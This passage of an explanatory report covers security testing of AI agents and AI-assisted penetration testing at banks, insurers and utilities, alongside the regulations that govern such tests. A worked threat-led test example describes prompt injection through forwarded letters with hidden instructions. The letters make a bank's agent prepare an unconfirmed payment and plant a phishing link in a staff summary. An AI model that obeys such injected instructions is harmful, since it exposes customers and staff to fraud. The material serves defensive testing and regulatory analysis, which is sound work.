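The university study used models from 2025, so its results understate what AI testers can do now. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could secure their software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

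Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. That is a large advance for penetration testing, because testers can show that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit.

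The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model use, so part of the increase may have come from searching harder. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Those tools had already examined curl, so there may not have been much left to find.

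By summer, searching for flaws with AI could be very cheap. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw that let strangers run their own code on websites built with WordPress. It was the first flaw of that kind in WordPress's core in almost ten years. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. That figure excludes the researchers' time and any unsuccessful searches elsewhere, and the company sells related services. Still, the computing for a hundred such searches would cost less than a conventional penetration test.

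A 2024 audit of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how a security assessment can become outdated. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code. *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (Pronskiy, 2025) lists a threat model, manual code review, tests of the running software and checks of its cryptography. The audit found 27 vulnerabilities (Heise, *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*). On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two more critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, which researchers had found with the help of AI (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, but they may have been outside the audit's scope, so the audit was not necessarily careless.

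Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers noticed the bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. In 2026 a team at Calif built working exploits with AI. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that the maintainers knew about the issue. If the bank has old reports that list findings as "not exploitable", it should ask testers to re-examine them with current models, because the label may only mean that nobody had managed to exploit them yet.

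### Cheaper tests and faster attackers

The main advantage of AI testers is that the bank can use them often. With an annual test, a flaw introduced by a new tool, prompt or model could go unnoticed for up to a year. An AI agent could attack the duplicate system after every change, and again whenever a stronger testing model appears.

Someone still has to check what ARTEMIS reports. Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour needs two hours for each of the 11 reports from the cheaper version. Checking them would cost $1,320, more than four times the $291 that the model cost to run. Newer models produce fewer false positives, according to Epoch AI, but they also examine far more software. In the first week of a project with OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes maintainers who have to separate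 real flaws from plausible false ones. In that project, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos-class models said people still had to direct the models and validate their work. A small organisation may therefore run short of people who can assess and fix the flaws, rather than people who can test for them.

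An AI tester can also damage a live system. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow down important services and that some attacks on databases can alter or delete data. Human testers can cause the same harm, but an agent with several sub-agents can cause it on many machines at once. The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection from the system it is testing. In the university study, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while an IT staff member monitored the network. The agents stayed within their scope, but two supervised runs of ARTEMIS are weak evidence that unsupervised runs would be safe. The bank should use AI testers mainly on its duplicate system and have a person supervise any run on the live one. For the utility, there is a strong case for keeping them off the live operational network entirely.

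Attackers can use the same models, and they need only one flaw they can exploit. A published fix helps them because they can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. WordPress released its fix on 17 July, and Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first probes for the flaw late that evening. The first attempts to exploit the PHP flaw came four days before its fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

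The damage from the PHP flaws appears to have been smaller than many people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of successful attacks in late October. However, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used an AI-assisted exploit to take control of 25 servers. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The limited damage doesn't settle that, because patching may have prevented many attacks. According to Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026), the flaws set off mass patching worldwide.

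*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same route of attack a month later. An organisation that had installed the October fixes and closed the matter would have been exposed again. Rerunning the old attacks might not have revealed the new flaw, so a retest also needs to look for other ways to reach the same result.

On balance, frequent AI testing is worthwhile for an organisation that can fix the flaws it finds, since criminals can search the same software anyway. But if the bank's own staff choose the AI tester's targets, run it and decide which findings to report, the result is a self-assessment, however capable the model is. An independent evaluator would also need to see the findings that the bank dismisses as false.

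## Requirements and tests for banks, insurers and payment firms

Financial firms have less freedom than most companies to decide how they test their security. Regulators and the card industry set minimum testing frequencies, restrict who may do the testing, and supervise the tests at the most important firms. Few of their rules mention AI, but most apply to AI systems that handle payments or customer records, because the law treats these as information systems.

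### Yearly tests under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms. All but the smallest firms must test every system that supports a "critical or important" function at least once a year. The tests can range from questionnaires and vulnerability scans to source-code reviews and penetration tests, so a firm can meet the yearly requirement without anyone attacking its AI agent. The testers must be independent, but they may be employees if the firm avoids conflicts of interest.

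The bank first has to decide whether its agent supports a critical function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances or interrupt its services. Payments qualify. The bank has a reason to avoid the "critical" label, because it also requires contract terms that the model supplier may resist. The bank could argue that the agent only prepares payments and that customers can use the app if the agent breaks down. This argument is fair for outages but weak for fraud, since the agent can put payments into the clerks' queue.

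*DORA*, published by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists larger changes, upgrades and incidents as reasons to test again, in addition to the yearly minimum. A new version of the rented model should count as a larger change, even if the bank's own engineers have altered nothing. The FMA also notes that the DORA regulation does not refer to a specific testing standard, and that Austria has no special accreditation for testers who carry out the ordinary tests. The bank therefore has to choose a method and judge the testers' competence itself.

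Selected firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test on their live systems at least every three years, though authorities can change the interval. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the selection criteria, which cover firms including systemically important banks, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in payments in each of the previous two years. An insurer must exceed several thresholds, including €1.5 billion in premiums and €10 billion set aside for claims, and at least one higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums. Authorities can exempt a firm that meets the criteria if its risks don't justify the test, and they can select other kinds of firm, such as crypto companies.

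Banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly must use external testers for these tests. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must hire external testers for every third test.

### American rules and the card standard

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule sets the testing schedule for financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, car-finance companies and tax preparers. They must have a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months, unless they have effective continuous monitoring. Companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt. The monitoring exception could matter for AI, because a tool that looks for outdated software and odd logins would probably miss a successful prompt injection. The rule does not mention AI or require outside testers.

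National banks follow separate security guidelines issued by their own regulators. The banks must test their main controls regularly and have independent people conduct or review the tests, but each bank sets the frequency according to its own risk assessment. A car-finance company therefore has a stricter written timetable than a national bank, although examiners can object if a bank tests too little.

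New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. At least once a year, a qualified employee or outsider must run a penetration test from both inside and outside the firm's network. Small firms are exempt from this requirement. The largest firms must also have independent audits of their security programme. Internal auditors may carry these out if the firm cannot influence their decisions.

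The department published guidance on AI in October 2024. It explains how existing duties apply to deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks, theft of data from AI systems and dependence on suppliers, without adding new requirements. It suggests that firms watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information, which is directly useful for the bank's agent. The guidance does not explain how to test an agent, so a firm could meet Part 500 with a yearly penetration test that does not include the model.

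PCI DSS, the card industry's standard, applies by contract to any firm that stores, processes or transmits card data. Under Requirement 11.3, firms must run internal and external vulnerability scans at least every three months and after significant changes. An approved scanning company must do the quarterly external scans. In an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, such companies certified a deliberately flawed online shop. Under Requirement 11.4, firms must run internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent of the systems under test. The firm must correct exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to confirm the fixes.

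These requirements may apply to the bank's agent even if the bank did not plan for them. If customers put card numbers in their emails, the mailbox, the agent's logs and possibly the model supplier's computers all handle card data. The simplest remedy is to remove the numbers before the model reads the message, then test whether any get through.

In 2025, the card council published two sets of guidance on AI. One lets the assessors who check compliance use AI but leaves the conclusions to people. The other gives principles for using AI in payment environments. Neither replaces the requirements for scans and penetration tests.

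### Model validation is a different check

Banks have long employed people to check their models, and a supplier or manager might offer a validation report as evidence of security. In model risk management, validators who did not build the model assess whether it is sound enough for its purpose. They examine its assumptions and data, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and check that staff monitor it in use.

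Suppose the bank's model predicts 200 defaults in a group of 10,000 borrowers, and 350 occur. A validator would ask whether the economy changed, the data were poor or the method was wrong, none of which requires an attacker. A security tester would ask whether someone could alter the borrowers' records, steal the model or find false answers on an application form that reliably produce a good score. The model could do well in either review and badly in the other.

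Validators are independent of the developers, which makes their critical review useful. But they usually work for the bank, so their review is a first-party evaluation, like an internal audit.

The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on model risk management from April 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Two other bank regulators, the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) and the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), issued the same guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies to every institution the agency supervises.

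The new guidance covers conventional AI models, such as a machine-learning credit score, but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It would therefore not cover the bank's agent. The guidance is also weak where it does apply, since the FDIC stated that it contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

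Leaving agents out may be sensible, because validation methods built for numerical predictions don't transfer easily to a system that writes emails and calls tools. But it also leaves American banks without a shared idea of what validating an agent well would involve. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026). The ordinary security guidelines still apply to these systems in the meantime.

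### Singapore's AI guidelines

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has taken the opposite approach. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms may introduce them in two phases. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Those on AI life cycle controls and the firm's capabilities apply a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

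Under Singapore's AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions, a firm's board and senior management must have clear responsibility for AI risks. The firm must identify and manage those risks from an AI system's development to its retirement, and should do so in proportion to its own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). A firm remains accountable for the AI in its services even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

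These are supervisory expectations, not law. Breaking them is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm. MAS's older technology risk guidelines recommend a penetration test at least once a year for systems directly accessible from the internet. A Singaporean bank with an agent like the one in the example would need to read both sets, because the older one has the more definite testing schedule.

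MAS has yet to issue rules for AI agents and intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) describes joint work with financial companies on a framework for agents. In the meantime, banks can use a risk management toolkit from MAS and a handbook on guardrails for generative AI from the banks' association, both published in March 2026. *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2026) describes both publications.

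### A threat-led test, step by step

The most demanding test in these rules is the threat-led test under DORA. Its procedure comes from TIBER-EU, a framework the ECB published in 2018 for imitating realistic attacks on financial firms. The European Commission's regulation made nearly the same procedure compulsory for firms that authorities select. A threat-led test covers a firm's people, processes and technology together, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation.

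**Preparation.** The authority notifies the bank, which appoints a small control team to manage the test. The team's leader needs direct access to the board and enough seniority to make decisions. The test gets a code name, and almost nobody else may know it is happening. In particular, the bank must not tell the blue team, the staff who defend its systems.

The authority assigns test managers, who take part in every phase. They check the bank's choice of testers before it signs a contract and can block unsuitable testers. The bank still pays the testers, which gives them some reason to please it, but it cannot secretly narrow the test or hide the result. The rules strongly encourage authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test.

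The team of testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other members with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The required skills include social engineering (manipulating people), physical break-ins and knowledge of the bank's business. They don't include experience with AI, so the control team has to ask for it.

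Within six months of the notification, the bank submits a scope document that its board has approved. The document lists every critical or important function, gives reasons for leaving any out of the test, and proposes "flags", the goals that testers try to reach. For payments, the flag might be to move €1 between two test accounts without the account holder's confirmation.

**Threat intelligence.** A separate outside provider then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what attackers could learn about it. The provider looks for stolen staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and employees' online posts. In this example, it finds a job advertisement that names the software behind the agent, and a criminal group that defrauds banks with forged business letters.

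**Scenarios.** The control team leader selects at least three attack scenarios. Together, the provider's proposals must cover loss of service, corrupted data and disclosure of confidential information. The bank chooses scenarios involving an extortion gang that tries to stop payments, a spy who wants the records of prominent customers, and the group that forges letters. In the third scenario, the group attacks the payment system through the agent.

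At most one scenario may be based on an anticipated future threat rather than a known attacker. This keeps tests realistic, but it could delay tests of new AI attacks until criminals have used them. If a bank's intelligence provider finds no group that attacks AI agents, the bank should consider using that one scenario to test its agent.

The testers have at least 12 weeks for the attack. They begin by having a test customer forward the agent a letter that contains hidden instructions. The agent tries to prepare a payment, but the repair from the earlier penetration test works, and the payment service refuses the payment because the customer has not confirmed it in the app.

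The testers then try another route. The agent also writes case summaries for staff, and a second letter makes it include a link in one of them. A clerk trusts the summary because it comes from the bank's own system, follows the link and types a password into the testers' imitation of a login page, which gives them access to the clerk's account. The earlier test had left out the clerks, and testing on a duplicate could not have shown how a busy clerk reacts. Mroczka and Piekutowski (2026), one of whom works for Poland's financial regulator, note that threat-led tests can cover people as well as technology.

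In week eight the testers are stuck because the clerk's account can't reach the system that releases payments. With the authority's agreement, the control team gives them a "leg-up", in this case an account with wider access, which they use to move the €1. Their report has to mention the leg-up, because the result shows only what an attacker could do with such an account, not that an attacker could have obtained one.

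If the blue team notices the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, the authority can allow the testers and the blue team to work together for the rest of the attack phase.

After the attack phase, the bank tells the blue team about the test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team then writes its own, which lists each action it detected and the matching log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase, both teams replay the attack together, step by step. The agent's log contains the summary with the link but not the letter that caused it, so the defenders could not have traced the attack to its source. The two teams also try variations that the testers had no time for.

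**Remediation.** The bank sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed measure, its priority, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. In this example, the bank might remove links from the agent's summaries, log every document the agent reads, and give clerks a passwordless login method.

**Attestation.** After the test, the authority issues a document confirming that the bank followed the rules. It states the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack phase and whether the testers were employees. It does not have to include any findings, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose defenders stopped every attempt. A business customer can learn from it that a serious test took place, but not how the bank performed. The attestation's main purpose is to let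 authorities in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it.

The process would take about 60 weeks from notification to repair plan if the bank used all the time allowed and the attack phase lasted the minimum 12 weeks, even if the authority approved every document immediately. The supplier could replace the model more than once in that time, so the bank should rerun the two letters on the current model before deciding how to repair the agent.

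### Safeguards for an attack on live systems

A test on live systems can crash a server, corrupt records or expose customers' data. The rules therefore forbid testers from intentionally interrupting critical functions or testing systems outside the scope. Testers must have insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence. After the test, they must remove their software and securely delete any passwords they captured. The control team leader can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances.

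An AI agent needs some extra precautions, because it may react to the testers' text in ways that nobody intended. For the test in the example, sensible conditions would be:

- The testers send letters only from test customers' accounts, and the payment service blocks any transfer from those accounts to a real customer.
- They put no hostile text into help articles or shared memory, where the agent could retrieve it while serving somebody else.
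- Each letter contains a harmless marker, so that the control team can find every copy afterwards, including copies in summaries and logs.
- Someone on the control team watches the payment queue while the testers work and can disconnect the agent's tools within minutes.
- A named person at the model supplier knows about the test, so that the supplier does not block the bank's account.

These conditions make the test less realistic, because a criminal would be willing to plant text in a help article. The testers can try that on the duplicate system or during the replay instead.

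Secrecy also limits the number of attempts. Testers could send hundreds of letters to the duplicate, but sending that many to the live system would soon expose them. If they sent five independent letters and none worked, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 45%. A threat-led test therefore poorly measures how well a model resists prompt injection. It provides much better evidence of what happens after one letter succeeds and whether anyone notices.

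### What supervised tests have found

Britain has the longest public record of such tests. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the scheme influenced TIBER-EU. British regulators select important banks, insurers and market operators for testing and publish anonymised reports on common weaknesses.

The 2025 report draws on 13 tests. Testers found unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, weak passwords, staff accounts with too much access, poor separation between parts of a network, and monitoring tools that failed to detect attacks. They also managed to manipulate employees. Earlier reports list much the same weaknesses. Since these are some of the country's best-funded firms, this suggests that basic security is hard to maintain in a large organisation, even with money and regular supervision.

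The reports support few conclusions beyond that. Thirteen firms chosen for their importance do not represent the financial sector. Readers generally can't tell how many firms had a particular weakness, how serious it was, or whether testers needed help to reach it. The firms also change from year to year, so a recurring weakness does not prove that any one firm failed to repair it. The reports have good reason to keep firms anonymous, because a list of weak banks would help criminals, but regulators could publish counts for each type of weakness without naming anyone.

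In 2024, the ECB ran a cyber stress test of 109 banks. It assumed that an attack had already damaged the databases of each bank's core systems and asked how the bank would respond. All the banks answered a questionnaire, and 28 also carried out a real recovery test. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. The test was not meant to show whether an attacker could get in, and for the 81 banks that only answered the questionnaire, it was closer to a self-assessment than to an attack test.

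None of these publications gives separate results for AI agents. Supervised testers may have attacked some agents, but the public reports don't show how often one gave them a way into a payment system. The general findings are still relevant, because an agent with too much access, on a poorly separated network and under monitoring that doesn't recognise the attack, combines several weaknesses that testers keep finding.

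### Dependence on a few model suppliers

Many financial firms rent models from the same few companies and so share the same weaknesses, but none of them can test a supplier's internal systems without permission. DORA deals with this through contracts, shared tests and direct oversight.

Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier for other services. The contract must then include:

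- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, its chosen auditor and the authority
- the supplier's participation in threat-led tests
- notice of developments that could seriously affect the service
- help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand
- a transition period during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere

A large model company may refuse to let hundreds of customers inspect its offices. DORA allows the parties to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights, and the supplier will probably suggest its SOC 2 report. The bank should accept the report only for the matters it covers. For example, the bank could reasonably rely on the accountant's sample testing of who at the supplier can open customers' emails, but it would still want permission to attack the model through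 a test account. For technically complex services, the bank must also verify that its auditors have the right skills, which is a good reason not to send a general IT auditor to a model company.

The law does not mention some contract terms that matter for AI. The bank should ask for a fixed model version, a warning before the supplier changes the filters around the model, and a promise not to train models on customers' emails. Few banks are large enough to insist on all of this alone. Their strongest argument is that they may not legally use the model for a critical function without the compulsory terms, so a supplier that wants such customers has to offer those terms.

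Banks can also test a supplier together. If a threat-led test might harm the supplier's other customers or the confidentiality of their data, the supplier may hire an external tester for a pooled test, which one of the participating banks directs. At least one scenario must cover the supplier's own systems. This is probably the most practical arrangement for a supplier that serves thousands of businesses outside finance. Its weakness is that the supplier signs the contract with the tester, so the directing bank and the authority need to watch the choice of tester and the scope closely.

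European regulators can directly supervise critical suppliers, judged by how many major financial firms rely on them and how hard they would be to replace. Indirect reliance counts too, so a model company could qualify even if banks reach its models only through a cloud provider. Inspectors can enter a critical supplier's premises, examine its records and make recommendations. The supplier may reject a recommendation but must give reasons, and the regulators can publish its refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service.

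The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies on it. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer AI models, but no company whose main business is developing models. A bank that rents a model directly from a specialist developer therefore could not assume that European inspectors had examined that developer.

The bank must also have a tested plan for leaving its supplier. For the agent, that means keeping a second model ready and testing it on both the ordinary tasks and the stored attacks before an emergency. Otherwise, the bank might respond to an outage by switching to a model that follows hostile instructions in the letters it reads.

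### Requirements by type of firm

The table leaves out exemptions for small firms. "Staff" means employees who are independent of the system under test.

| Firm | Main rules on testing | Minimum frequency | Who may test | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemically important EU bank | DORA | Critical systems yearly; threat-led test every three years | Staff or outsiders for yearly tests; only outsiders for threat-led tests if the ECB supervises the bank directly | No |
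| EU insurer or payment firm above the size thresholds | DORA | Critical systems yearly; threat-led test every three years | Staff or outsiders; outsiders for at least every third threat-led test | No |
| Other EU financial firm | DORA | Critical systems yearly | Staff or outsiders | No |
| Important British bank or insurer | CBEST | Regulators decide | Accredited outside firms | Not specifically |
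| US national bank | Regulators' security guidelines | The bank decides according to risk | Staff or outsiders conduct or review the tests | No; the separate model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI |
| US mortgage broker, car-finance company or similar | Safeguards Rule | Penetration test yearly and vulnerability assessment every six months, unless monitoring is continuous | No requirement for outsiders | No |
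| Firm with a New York financial licence | Part 500 | Penetration test yearly | Qualified staff or outsiders | Only in guidance |
| Any firm that handles card data | PCI DSS | Scans every three months; penetration tests yearly | Approved company for quarterly external scans; qualified staff or outsiders for the rest | Only in guidance |
| Financial firm in Singapore | MAS guidelines on technology risk and on AI | Penetration test yearly for systems open to the internet; AI checks in proportion to risk | The firm decides according to risk | Yes, with further guidance on agents under discussion |

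## Requirements and tests for power, water and other critical infrastructure

European supervisors can require large banks to undergo test attacks on their live systems. The same test on an electricity company's control network could black out a town or injure a technician. Evaluators of industrial systems therefore mostly attack copies, and then have to work out how much of the result applies to the real plant.

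### How a routine test can stop a plant

Testers of office networks often begin with a ping sweep, one of the gentlest tests, which checks every address on a network for a device. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, describe a sweep that made a nine-foot robotic arm swing 180 degrees, although its controller had been in standby. Another sweep, meant only to list the devices in a chip factory, froze a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third case, consultants hired to test a natural gas utility's office network strayed into a part that connected directly to the control system. They locked up the control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

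Some of this fragility comes from age. Industrial equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and it may have too little memory for modern security software. In 2006 a nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down a reactor after controllers for its water pumps stopped responding. Engineers later found that the controllers crashed when they received too much network traffic.

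Security updates can be dangerous too. At NASA, a security patch restarted a computer that controlled a large engineering oven. The oven stopped running, a fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside, and the restart kept the alarm from sounding. An evaluator who recommends an update to a power company therefore has to ask who will test it first and when the next planned outage is, which may be months away.

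Security priorities for critical infrastructure also differ from a bank's. Stouffer and colleagues put human safety first and protection of the physical process second. In their example of a power plant, false or missing sensor readings could do great harm, while leaked readings do none. In a control room, locking an account after three wrong passwords, as a bank sensibly would, could shut out an operator during an emergency.

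The guide is NIST's main advice on the subject, and nobody certifies companies against it. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision that would add or expand guidance on AI, machine learning and digital twins (software copies of physical equipment).

### AI that advises and AI that issues commands

The utility's assistant drafts orders for an engineer to decide on, whereas an AI system at a hypothetical waterworks sets the chlorine dose itself. A wrong draft does no harm until someone accepts it, but a wrong dose can reach customers before anyone checks it. CISA and its partners make the same distinction in their joint guidance of December 2025. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice, and add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in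 these environments.

In the most important test for the waterworks, testers bypass the AI, send an excessive dose command straight to a spare controller and check that the controller refuses it. They also check that the AI cannot change the dose limit, that the controller keeps a safe dose when a sensor fails, and that a late answer from the AI has no effect. For the utility, the main question is whether engineers catch bad drafts.

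A system meant only to advise can end up making decisions without any change to its software. If checking an order properly takes five minutes and engineers approve most orders in 20 seconds, the model is in effect making the decision. Evaluators should therefore look at approval times before accepting that a system only advises.

### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. A company that follows it divides its plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. It also identifies the conduits, which are the connections that carry data between zones. The utility might put the breaker controllers in one zone, the control room in a second and the assistant in a third, in which case the feed that copies logs to the assistant would be a conduit.

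The company then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills, level 3 against those with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. Evaluators can test against these targets. For example, a level 3 zone fails if a tester can enter it with a factory-set password.

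Private certification bodies assess products, complete control systems and suppliers' development processes. A buyer can easily read too much into a certificate, because the plant's engineers may have switched off protective functions that the certified controller has. The technical requirements for systems date from 2013 and those for components from 2019. They include access control and input checks but, because of their age, no test for prompt injection.

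### NERC CIP

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes compulsory security standards, known as CIP, for companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards. Regional bodies audit the companies, at least every three years for the main grid operators, and can propose fines. One American energy company had to pay $10 million in 2019. The auditors come from outside the companies, but they check compliance and don't test the network by attacking it.

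NERC's *CIP-010-4* contains the testing intervals. Companies sort their systems into high, medium and low impact, according to the damage that their loss or misuse could do to the grid. The main duties are:

- **High and medium impact:** a vulnerability assessment at least every 15 months, which may be a paper exercise.
- **High impact:** an active assessment at least every 36 months where technically feasible, either in a test environment or on the live system in a way that minimises harm.
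- **New equipment for high-impact systems:** an active assessment before connection, except in emergencies or for like-for-like replacements.

The company must also record a plan for dealing with the weaknesses it finds. It may use its own staff for all of this, and the standard does not require a penetration test.

These rules probably don't cover the utility's assistant, because they mainly apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and the assistant's drafts wait for an engineer. NERC's separate rules on protecting grid information may still apply to the logs the assistant reads.

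Covering it would not solve the problem either. CIP-010-4 requires a company to keep a baseline of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise any departure from it. That baseline does not include a model on a supplier's computers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing the baseline, so the utility's change process may never register it. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with services to sell, but anyone can check its argument against the list of baseline items. An evaluator can ask the utility when the model last changed and check whether the change records include that update.

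Most grid computers fall into the low-impact category and have fewer requirements, according to FERC. NERC has found that the grid increasingly depends on these systems, as Georgoulis summarises in *CIP Roadmap*. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger controls for them in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP–003–11*. On the same day, it approved 11 modified standards in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* that make it easier to run several virtual computers on one machine. One of them is NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which replaces the earlier standard on assessments.

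Neither order deals with rented AI models, but NERC's proposed "100-series" might. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes it as a parallel, more flexible set of standards for cloud and third-party services. FERC staff found in their audits that outside cloud services pose a continuing risk, according to RTO Insider's *critical infrastructure protection (CIP)*. The American Public Power Association reported that a NERC vice president has acknowledged that the grid is changing faster than the standards.

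Slides published by Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies, show NERC's survey ranking of 21 risks. Attacks on AI tools came 18th, well below the compromise of cloud services, which came eighth. The low ranking may be fair while few utilities give AI access to their control systems. But NERC also judges likelihood partly by historical precedent, which tends to rank new kinds of attack low.

### NIS2, the British framework and the gap in water

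The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, drinking water, waste water, transport, health and other sectors. These organisations must manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and have procedures for checking whether their security measures work. These duties apply to a European utility whether or not its AI assistant counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The directive sets no testing interval and does not require a penetration test.

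Supervision is the stronger part of NIS2. For "essential" entities, which include most large energy and water companies, national authorities can inspect sites, make random checks, run security scans and order an audit by an independent body, normally at the company's expense. Given the accidents with robotic arms and wafers, an authority would be wise to let the plant's engineers decide which equipment a scan may reach. For "important" entities, usually smaller or in less critical sectors, authorities act only when they have signs that an entity has broken the rules.

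The Cyber Assessment Framework, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists outcomes that a company should achieve, such as controlling who can reach essential systems. Version 4.0, published in August 2025, has 41 outcomes and covers AI more than earlier versions did. Assessors compare the company's practice with indicators for each outcome and grade it as achieved, not achieved or, for some outcomes, partially achieved. Regulators choose the grades they expect. A company usually grades itself first, and its regulator can then inspect it or require an outside review. An evaluator can make the grades more reliable by asking for a test result to support each outcome graded as achieved.

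American water utilities face much weaker requirements than operators of the high-voltage grid. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but the utilities themselves certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so. In 2023 the agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. In May 2024 it reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the 2018 law's basic requirements. Inspectors may have chosen systems that looked weak, so the national rate could be lower. A town whose waterworks buys an AI system to control chemical dosing can't assume that any outsider has examined the AI.

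### Turning the joint guidance into tests

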